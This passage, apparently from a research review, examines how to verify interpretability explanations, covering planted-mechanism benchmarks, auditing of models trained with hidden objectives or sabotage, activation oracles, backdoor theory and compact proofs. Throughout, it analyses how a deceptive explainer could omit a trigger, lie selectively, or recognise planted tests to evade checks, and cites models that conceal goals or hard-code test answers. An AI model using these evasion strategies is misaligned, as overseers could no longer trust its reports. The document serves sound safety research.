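### Experiments chosen by the explainer

In HyVE's work on Llama, Claude corrected a mistake by running an experiment it had chosen itself. It first guessed that one head was the main carrier of the third number, and predicted that ablating the head would reduce accuracy. Accuracy didn't change, which showed that the guess was wrong. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup, and confirmed this by ablating it together with the two heads that normally carry that number.

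Another experiment could not have exposed the error in the explanation it was meant to test. One of the small models computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the right answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An early MLP marks each x, and a later head attends equally to all the positions so far and averages the marks. An agent wrongly described this head as attending mainly to the x's. The validation plan was to ablate the head and check whether the damage varied with the fraction. That tests whether the computation needs the head, but the damage would be much the same whether the head attended equally to every letter or favoured the x's.

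Language models often choose tests of this kind without intending to mislead. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a game in which the player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as "all odd", and proposes other triples to work out the rule. With ordinary instructions, every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it. Models that proposed more triples that broke their guess tended to find the rule more often. For the six models that reason at length before answering, prompts that encouraged them to consider opposites or an alternative rule raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent. An agent that labels a component faces a similar choice at every step, although the game has nothing to do with neural networks and a test that fits the current guess can sometimes refute it.

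Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong hypothesis will pass. Suppose a wrong hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of passing the experiment the agent designs for it. If the agent can try three wrong hypotheses, stopping at the first success, the chance that one passes rises to 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). A reader who sees only the successful experiment can't correct for this, which is one reason to keep failed and incomplete experiments visible, as Khan and colleagues advise.

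An explainer can deliberately mislead without falsifying any results. For the neuron that responds to legal language and a secret password, it could run twenty patching experiments on contracts without the password and report every number accurately. Rerunning the code would confirm those numbers, but readers would still have to trust the explainer's choice of what to measure. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes a system that reviews whether interpretability agents followed their plans, whether their experiments can be reproduced and whether their findings generalise. The twenty experiments could easily pass the first two checks. The third could expose the omission, but only if the reviewer chose new cases that included the password.

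Unlike a causal scrubbing hypothesis, an English description doesn't determine which experiments would test it. But after the explainer has committed to its description, someone else could choose the experiments, perhaps a second agent that looks for omissions, as the rival does in causal scrubbing.

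## Models built with known answers

Published circuits were an unreliable answer key because some of the human descriptions were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a known mechanism or behaviour into a model and asking the explainer to find it. A correct answer is evidence of the explainer's ability, but it doesn't verify any explanation of a naturally trained model. This evidence helps a user only if explainers that find planted mechanisms can also find learned ones.

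### Functions described from the outside

In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues generated more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of neural networks. About 1,000 take numbers and 1,000 transform strings. Others report how closely a word relates to a concept, such as plants, or look up a fact, such as a country's capital. An explainer can run a function on any input but can't read its code.

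Many of the functions include a complication. Some have added noise, some combine two simpler functions, and some have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America. An explainer that tests only countries outside South America, such as Japan and Mexico, will miss that exception.

For numeric functions, the explainer writes its own code *g*, and the researchers compare it with the true function *f*:

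error = average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / average of *f*(*x*)²

The averages run over *x* from −128 to 128, and an error below 0.1 counts as a success. Small exceptions barely affect this score. Suppose a function returns |*x*| everywhere except between 0 and 20, where it returns about 64. The answer "|*x*|" omits the exception but still passes, with an error of only about 0.04. Schwettmann and colleagues also ask the explainer where any such interval starts and ends, which would expose the omission.

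To test many of the written descriptions, a language model uses the description to pick the matching input–output pair from three options, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. The description "gives a country's capital" would pass if the matching pair were "Germany, Berlin", even if the function has an exception for South America.

The best agent, a language model that chose its own inputs, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Its descriptions tended to capture the overall behaviour but miss local details. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the figure is out of date, but a misleading explainer would still hide something in the local details. The neuron that responds to legal language and a secret password, for example, follows a simple rule with one small exception, the password.

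Explainers in FIND see only inputs and outputs, so the benchmark doesn't test claims about mechanism. Two networks could compute the same function in different ways, and the same description would be right for both.

### Circuits written into the weights

To test claims about mechanism, researchers need a network whose internal steps they know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights without training. Each component carries out a known step of the program, such as marking every "x" in the earlier example, so researchers can use the program as an answer key for what each component does.

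Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, in which many concepts may share the same neurons. *Tracr* acknowledges limits on what the programs can express and on how realistic the compiled networks are, and expects that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (2024) makes the networks more realistic by training them to contain a compiled program's circuit. The training uses interchange interventions, the swaps from tests of causal abstraction, and penalises the network when a swap changes its output differently from the program's. A network could meet this requirement and still use components outside the intended circuit, so a stricter version of the training also penalises any effect those components have on the output. The trained networks implemented the circuits correctly with this extra penalty but not without it.

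*InterpBench* used the collection's 86 small transformers to compare programs that search for circuits automatically. One program, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output noticeably. It identified the true circuits substantially better than Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask to select components or connections. *InterpBench* found no statistically clear difference between ACDC and a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

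*InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on these small networks won't give faithful results on the best language models. That is plausible for circuit searches, but success on the small networks doesn't support the conclusion that a method will work on a language model. Each small network performs a single algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Gemini's good results on small transformers, for example, didn't carry over to Llama-3-8B in the tests by Khan and colleagues.

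### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model and ask auditors to find it. The researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not which components do it, so the known answers cover the model's behaviour and motive but not its circuits.

The best-known example is the model that exploits supposed biases of reward models. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and auditors also investigated it with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, including an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing this.

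Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found the objective. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Both rates may overstate how well the agent would do on other models, because Anthropic's researchers also used this auditing game to develop it.

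Access to evidence about the invented paper made a large difference. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that agents did better when they could search only the early training data than when they could search all of it. Agents with all the data mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected the problem to be, while those limited to the early data found the Oxford documents almost immediately. NLAs let some agents succeed without any training data, but a natural objective might have no document that describes it so openly.

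### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single model with a planted behaviour can't show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them, and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted a behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. To prevent confession, one method trained the model to imitate answers with the confession removed. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original confession.

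The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. The researchers gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
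| A second model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's activations. They rely on prompts written by the second model, and without its help the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the auditor then investigated.

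Tools that read or change activations helped only on some models. When the researchers planted the behaviour with documents and used imitation to prevent confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When the researchers used KTO, the tools lowered it by more than three percentage points. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Every group contained the same 14 behaviours, so a tool's record with one planting method may not carry over even to another.

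The auditor can also fail even when its tool has found the right evidence. One model inserted the expected test answers into its code when it couldn't solve a problem. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for cheating. The score therefore depends on both what the tool reveals and how well the auditor uses it.

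Because any right guess among ten counts as success, an auditor can also succeed while making nine false accusations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did check for false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and someone tossing a coin for each of the five models would get them all right about 3 per cent of the time.

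### Activation oracles on planted and natural behaviour

One of the tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A user might take activations from a conversation and ask, "What is the model's secret word?" In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles for several models, including Gemma-2-9B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The question contains a placeholder for each activation *v*. At the placeholder, the researchers add *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, scaled to the same length:

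*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The oracles learned from about a million examples, in which they answered questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted nearby words. All the training activations came from ordinary models, so the planted secrets in the tests were new to the oracles.

In one test, 20 models had each learned to help a user guess a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method 52 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found cases where oracles helped a lot. In one, they used documents to plant a bias against AI regulation in models, then trained the models by imitation not to confess it. The auditor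 discovered the bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 14 with an oracle, 8 with an SAE, and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

Some of the oracles' other successes may be due to *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the words around an activation and answers from those. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes this problem, which could make an oracle appear to read the model's internal state when it is only reading the conversation. Text inversion is less likely to explain success in the secret-word test, because the conversation doesn't contain the word. The paper also found that the oracle's answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that it invented details when pressed to be specific.

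Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether such tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. They looked for odd responses to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to see what made the behaviour disappear. For example, Gemma-3-27B said that a function called randomNum, given the inputs 10 and 2, returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

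Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by 15 points or less. In some versions, Opus could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

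The tools helped in some cases, but these gains were offset by others in which the output was misleading or missed the relevant information. The outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never the connection between them. The NLA explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims about edits that did change the behaviour.

### Why success may not carry over

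Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave unusual content in the activations. If a conversation never mentions gold but the activations contain a strong signal for "gold", an auditor can guess that it is the secret word. By contrast, the cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt, and the difficulty was working out which part mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its representations. A harmful tendency that develops throughout ordinary training might be spread more widely and be harder to detect.

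Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data can make planted behaviours less conspicuous. Ordinary conversations made up 90 per cent of the secret-word models' training data, and the oracle still beat the earlier interpretability methods. Its success may therefore not be due entirely to unusual traces of narrow training, although the secret was still a single word that the model had learned to use in every game.

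The two sets of tests differ in task as well as in the origin of the behaviour, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of origin. In the planted tests, the auditor has to discover an unknown fact about the model. In the natural test, Opus already knows the behaviour and the proposed edit, and only has to predict the result. It can often do this by reading the conversation, so the tools have less to add. Some results may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment. A fairer comparison would use the same prediction task on planted behaviours.

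Karvonen and colleagues say that most of their natural behaviours were simple, and that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations. They also limited Opus to tools that only read activations, because patching or steering could have come close to running the experiment itself. The result is good evidence against relying on current activation-reading tools for causal claims, but these tools might still be able to detect a hidden belief or suspicion.

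There is some evidence that these tools also work on natural behaviour. An Anthropic agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also flagged unexpected behaviour in Claude 4 models, and an NLA's descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's language switching. But nobody knows how many natural problems these tools missed, so their detection rate for such problems is unknown. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could also guess the cause of the language switching from a description of the behaviour alone.

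### Mixing planted items with real ones

Planted features can also help detect deliberate deception. Suppose a user secretly adds 60 planted features to a million natural ones that an explainer has to describe. If the explainer can't tell which are planted and falsifies 5 per cent of its answers at random, the chance that it describes all 60 truthfully is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. The user therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one falsehood.

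If the explainer falsifies a share *q* of its answers, the user needs about 3/*q* planted items for the same probability. Detecting a rate of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300. The table shows how much the result depends on the explainer's behaviour:

| What the explainer does | Chance that 60 planted items expose a falsehood |
|---|---|
| Falsifies 5% of answers at random | 95% |
| Falsifies 1% of answers at random | 45% |
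| Falsifies 5%, but recognises 54 of the planted items and answers those truthfully | 26% |
| Falsifies one answer in a million at random | 0.006% |
| Recognises every planted item | 0% |

A clean result is therefore evidence against widespread falsification, but not against a few well-chosen lies. If the explainer lied about only 1 per cent of a million features, 10,000 descriptions would be false, and the result would not show which ones.

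The calculation also assumes that an honest explainer would describe every planted item correctly. If it instead gets 40 per cent of them wrong by mistake, the user should expect 24 wrong answers out of 60, and chance would often move that number up or down by four. Falsifying 5 per cent of the answers would add fewer than two wrong ones on average, because some of those would have been wrong anyway. The user would therefore have no good way to tell the lies from the mistakes.

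A misleading explainer is also likely to lie selectively. If it lies only about dangerous mechanisms, 60 planted features for punctuation and place names won't expose it. The planted items have to include the kinds of mechanisms it would lie about, and they have to look natural enough that the explainer doesn't detect the test.

### Whether an explainer could recognise the test

An explainer may have learned about a planted model from published papers, just as Claude could recite most of the Mary-and-John circuit from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the hidden-objective model. New planted models avoid this problem until their details appear in the training data of later explainers.

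Models also seem to recognise some tests that they haven't memorised. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of its responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. These figures are only as reliable as the NLA's descriptions, and they come from a model that was answering prompts rather than explaining another network. They don't establish that an explainer would notice a planted feature, but they make it unsafe to rule that out.

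The traces that make planted behaviours easy to find could also reveal that they are planted. If an auditor can find a secret word because its signal doesn't fit the conversation, a capable explainer could take the same mismatch as a sign of a test. Making planted behaviours less conspicuous would reduce this risk, but an honest explainer would then find them harder to describe and make more innocent mistakes.

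A user could instead test the explainer on natural behaviours whose causes researchers have already found by experiment. For example, the edits to Gemma's prompt give a measured cause for a mistake that nobody planted, so the explainer has no traces of planting to detect. This works only for claims that an experiment can settle, and the user would have to hide the results from the explainer.

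## Explanations tested on one set of inputs and relied on for others

An explainer that finds planted mechanisms may still fail on another network. Even within a single network, a verifier checks an explanation on a limited set of inputs, and users then rely on it for others. The explanation can be accurate throughout the *test distribution* (the inputs in the check and how often each kind occurs) but wrong outside it.

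### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in each of several datasets, including Quora questions, Wikipedia articles and books, and people looked for a pattern in each set. Neuron 221, for example, seemed to encode one clear concept on one dataset and a different one on another. The neurons they examined showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Directions that combine several neurons also showed different patterns on different datasets.

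An explanation can fit one dataset and fail on another partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is *m* + *d*, where *m* measures how far a sentence is about music and *d* how far it is about dates. In one dataset, *m* ranges from 0 to 10 while *d* stays close to 0, so the strongest examples are all about music. In another, the ranges are swapped, so the strongest examples are all about dates. "Music" and "dates" each predict the neuron's activation well on one dataset, but each describes only part of what the neuron responds to.

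BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction may resemble each other, even if that direction doesn't represent a concept. And people sometimes see a pattern in sentences that don't share one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which would reveal the flaws in both descriptions of the imaginary neuron. Either description could pass a test that takes the explainer's examples and the test texts from one collection, as OpenAI's did. Also sampling weaker activations, as EleutherAI's pipeline does, wouldn't fix this if all the texts still came from one narrow source.

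SAE features can also fail on new data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The features' performance varied across other datasets. Probes trained directly on the residual stream did better than SAE features on familiar data but were also unreliable on new data, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs.

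*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) investigated why classifiers built from SAE features do badly on shifted data. To test whether the classifiers were relying on irrelevant features, the researchers had o1, an OpenAI model, rank the features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed those that seemed irrelevant. This helped on some tasks, but they concluded that irrelevant features weren't the main cause. In one case, the classifier failed because the feature itself stopped working on the shifted data.

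### What 10,000 successful tests establish

The arithmetic for planted items also applies to ordinary tests. If an explanation passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. For *n* tests without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/*n*.

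| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, and the true rate may be zero. Doubling the number of tests only halves the limit, so it would take an impractical number of random tests to show that a failure is extremely rare. Heuristic arguments are meant to estimate such rates from the model's structure instead.

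The calculation also assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose that, for the neuron that responds to legal language and to a secret password, the description "legal language" fails only on texts with the password, and that one text in a million contains it. 10,000 random tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a text. If attackers later put the password in one text in a hundred, the description will fail 10 million times in a billion uses. That is more than 30 times the limit in the table, which applies only to the original distribution of texts.

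### Average and worst-case performance

An average can hide failures even within the test distribution. Suppose that ablating a component raises the right answer's score by 1 on 60 per cent of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is +0.2, which suggests that the component works against the right answer. On a dataset with the proportions reversed, the average is −0.2, suggesting the opposite. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note by a researcher who had encountered the problem twice, describes how conclusions from average effects can depend on the choice of dataset.

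In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the worst cases for three published circuits. They kept each circuit intact, replaced all other activations with those from another text, and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit. The divergence is zero if the two give every word the same probability. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement texts, making a million pairs.

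| Circuit | Average divergence | Exceeded by 1% of pairs | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Names in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst case for the Mary-and-John circuit was an ordinary sentence, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". Kisses and necklaces often appeared in the worst cases, so the researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their list of the ten worst pairs only weakly supports this, because four use the same sentence about a kiss and another four involve a basketball, but the researchers also offer other evidence for the pattern.

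The documentation circuit's failures were more consistent. Seven of its ten worst pairs used the same replacement text, which contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" although the original input didn't mention it. Components outside the circuit must therefore strongly influence the answer. The year circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases, although it had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests.

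The average divergence was lower with the replacement texts used in the original studies, which differed less from the input. For example, some sentences kept the same object and place but changed the names. Even with these replacements, the worst case for the Mary-and-John circuit was more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacements, so Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as only 1,000 independent samples. They also derive how many samples are needed to bound a circuit's divergence on most inputs. With 59 independent samples, for example, one can be 95 per cent confident that the divergence on at least 95 per cent of inputs is no higher than the largest one observed, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. This doesn't limit how large the divergence can be on the other 5 per cent.

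The researchers sampled inputs and inspected the worst ones. Despite the paper's title, they did not use a program to construct bad inputs, so the true worst case may be worse than any they found. Their Mary-and-John sentences included only eight objects, and they expect larger failures on unfamiliar inputs.

### New versions of the same task

Circuits can also fail when only the presentation of a task changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created variants of four tasks, including the Mary-and-John task and the one about the contents of boxes, by changing features such as the number of people, the sentence structure, or whether the prompt used names or single letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it worked on related variants in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

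In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. For example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list recovered 93 per cent of Qwen's performance on those questions, but 27 per cent on questions about the eighth object. Circuits for repeated sequences, however, worked on every variant tried.

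Testing an explanation on a mixture of inputs may not reveal that a model uses several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and looked for a single circuit in Llama. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means matching the full model. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. About 98 per cent of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to at least one of these two circuits. An explainer could therefore present the mixed circuit as one mechanism and still score well on both tasks.

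However, circuits that look different can still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for repeated sequences from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits contained different connections, but those found on rare tokens generally also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The same methods found a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules, so they can detect at least some changes of mechanism. Researchers therefore have to test whether an explanation carries over to new inputs, because they can't infer it from how similar the circuits look.

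These tests also have to use the circuit that the explainer submitted. The usual practice instead keeps every outgoing connection of any component the circuit uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections, and found that the usual practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Even the best-scoring circuit may not be the best one on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by automatic searches. For the program ACDC on the InterpBench networks, when tests replaced missing activations with those from other inputs, the circuit that matched the full model more closely did worse on new prompts in 8.4 per cent of comparisons. When tests used zeros instead, the figure rose to 51.9 per cent, so the score was no better than chance at picking the better circuit. The paper always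 measured performance on new prompts with activations from other inputs, so the ranking failed when the test conditions differed from those in which the circuit was later used.

### Leaving out a rare condition

A misleading explainer can exploit a difference between the test inputs and the inputs seen in later use. It can pass the test just by leaving out the password, choosing an omission that rarely matters in testing but is harmful in use. Anyone who knows the password can decide when the rare input occurs, so a low failure rate on random texts gives little assurance that the explanation is safe to rely on.

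Cryptography can make such a condition very hard to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly adds a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank's tests on ordinary applications show nothing unusual.

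The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The construction can add a backdoor to any classifier, but it guarantees secrecy only against a tester who can do no more than query the model, because somebody who can read the parameters might notice the part that checks signatures.

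Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the parameters and the training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer and random features. An efficient verifier that has only such a model and its data would accept the claim "this model has no backdoor" about equally often whether it was true or false. This rules out a general method that detects every backdoor by efficiently examining a finished network, but it doesn't establish that anyone can hide a backdoor this way in a large language model.

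### Catching a backdoor when somebody uses it

A defender may have a better chance after receiving the input that triggers the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
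3. The attacker writes a new function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could have symmetrical roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

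With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the *VC dimension* of the class of functions in use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, uses each learned function to predict the answer on the suspect input, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's actual answer, the defender raises an alarm. A backdoor's rarity makes it hard to find by random testing, but it helps the defender here because the small samples are unlikely to include any altered answers.

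Defence is harder when the defender has limited time. A class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But the researchers prove that no efficient defence works for general Boolean circuits of manageable size, under two assumptions from cryptography. They assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can efficiently scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that behave identically. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, changes one answer and scrambles the result. The defender then can't tell what the original answer was.

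A defender can sometimes recognise a trigger by how the model processes it. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, an answer that takes 30 tests to reach applies to one input in 2³⁰, or about a billion. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one random input in a million therefore needs 30 tests or more. A defender can treat any input that needs that many tests as a probable trigger, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues would like similar defences for other models but have few examples.

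They are interested in backdoors because an AI system might cooperate during training and behave differently when it detects that training is over. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because nobody selects that trigger at random. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction, although a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense. But investigators may have the training data and records of the training process, which the defender in the game doesn't. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) observes that letting the attacker choose the distribution makes defence harder, while choosing the trigger at random makes it easier, so theorems that set these conditions differently can't be ranked simply as more or less pessimistic.

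### Remedies and their gaps

A second party can search for inputs that break an explanation instead of sampling them at random. This is much more likely to reveal an omission such as the romantic sentences, if the pattern is real, and one failure refutes a claim about all inputs. But an unsuccessful search doesn't support the 3/*n* limit, because the inputs aren't a random sample. It also doesn't rule out failures, since the signature construction shows that a harmful input can exist that no efficient search would find.

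Tests can still miss inputs for which the explanation will be relied on, even if someone other than the explainer draws the tests after the explainer has committed to a description. An explainer can anticipate which conditions are too rare to appear in any of the tester's sources, even if the tester uses several, and an independent tester still doesn't know the password.

An explanation could instead state the range of inputs to which it applies. Rai and colleagues move toward this by grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms. For image models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves out components whose place in a circuit is unstable. Repeating the search on shifted images generally produced circuits that overlapped more with the originals than those from ordinary methods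 did, but results on one dataset varied widely.

A stated range helps only if the user can tell whether a new input is in it. "Ordinary English text" could include a contract with the password in the middle. A formal range, such as every sequence of five tokens from a fixed vocabulary, avoids this ambiguity. Compact proofs can give guarantees over every input in such a range, but the user still has to decide what to do with inputs outside it, which may be most inputs.

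After an explanation passes its tests, a monitor could keep checking it by comparing the neuron's activity with its description on every input and raising an alarm when they don't match. The monitor would raise an alarm if the neuron became strongly active on a recipe containing the password, even though nobody had thought to test for that. But it might not detect the password in a contract, because the description already predicts high activity there.

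Monitoring also requires accurate descriptions. As with rare features, false alarms could far outnumber real failures, and raising the alarm threshold to reduce them could also make the monitor miss real failures. Unless the monitor can stop the model before it acts, the first alarm may come only after the hidden behaviour has caused harm.

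## Compact proofs, in which an explanation shortens a guarantee

A proof can cover every input in a formally defined range, including the rare ones that random tests miss. The simplest proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on every input and count the right answers, but for most networks this would take far too long. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to shorten such proofs. If an explanation correctly describes how a network works, it should let a verifier skip most of the computation and still guarantee that the network answers a certain share of inputs correctly.

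### A bound that a false explanation can't inflate

A compact proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program *C* takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument *Q* establishes that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

*C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy(*M*), for every network *M* of the given design

Anyone can then run *C* on a particular network and get a guaranteed lower bound. *Q* is short compared with a network's weights, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the amount of computation *C* needs.

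The explanation guides the design of *C*, and researchers can also give *C* an explanation as a separate input, π. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires that the bound hold for every possible π. A program that accepted the explainer's accuracy figure would break this rule. Under the rule, a false explanation can loosen the bound, or reduce it to zero, but can't make it false. In most of the earlier tests, an explainer that searches for high scores may find a false explanation that passes, but here any higher bound it finds is true.

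However, the guarantee depends on *Q*. A hostile explainer could supply a program that always returns 100 per cent, so the user has to check the argument or write the program themselves.

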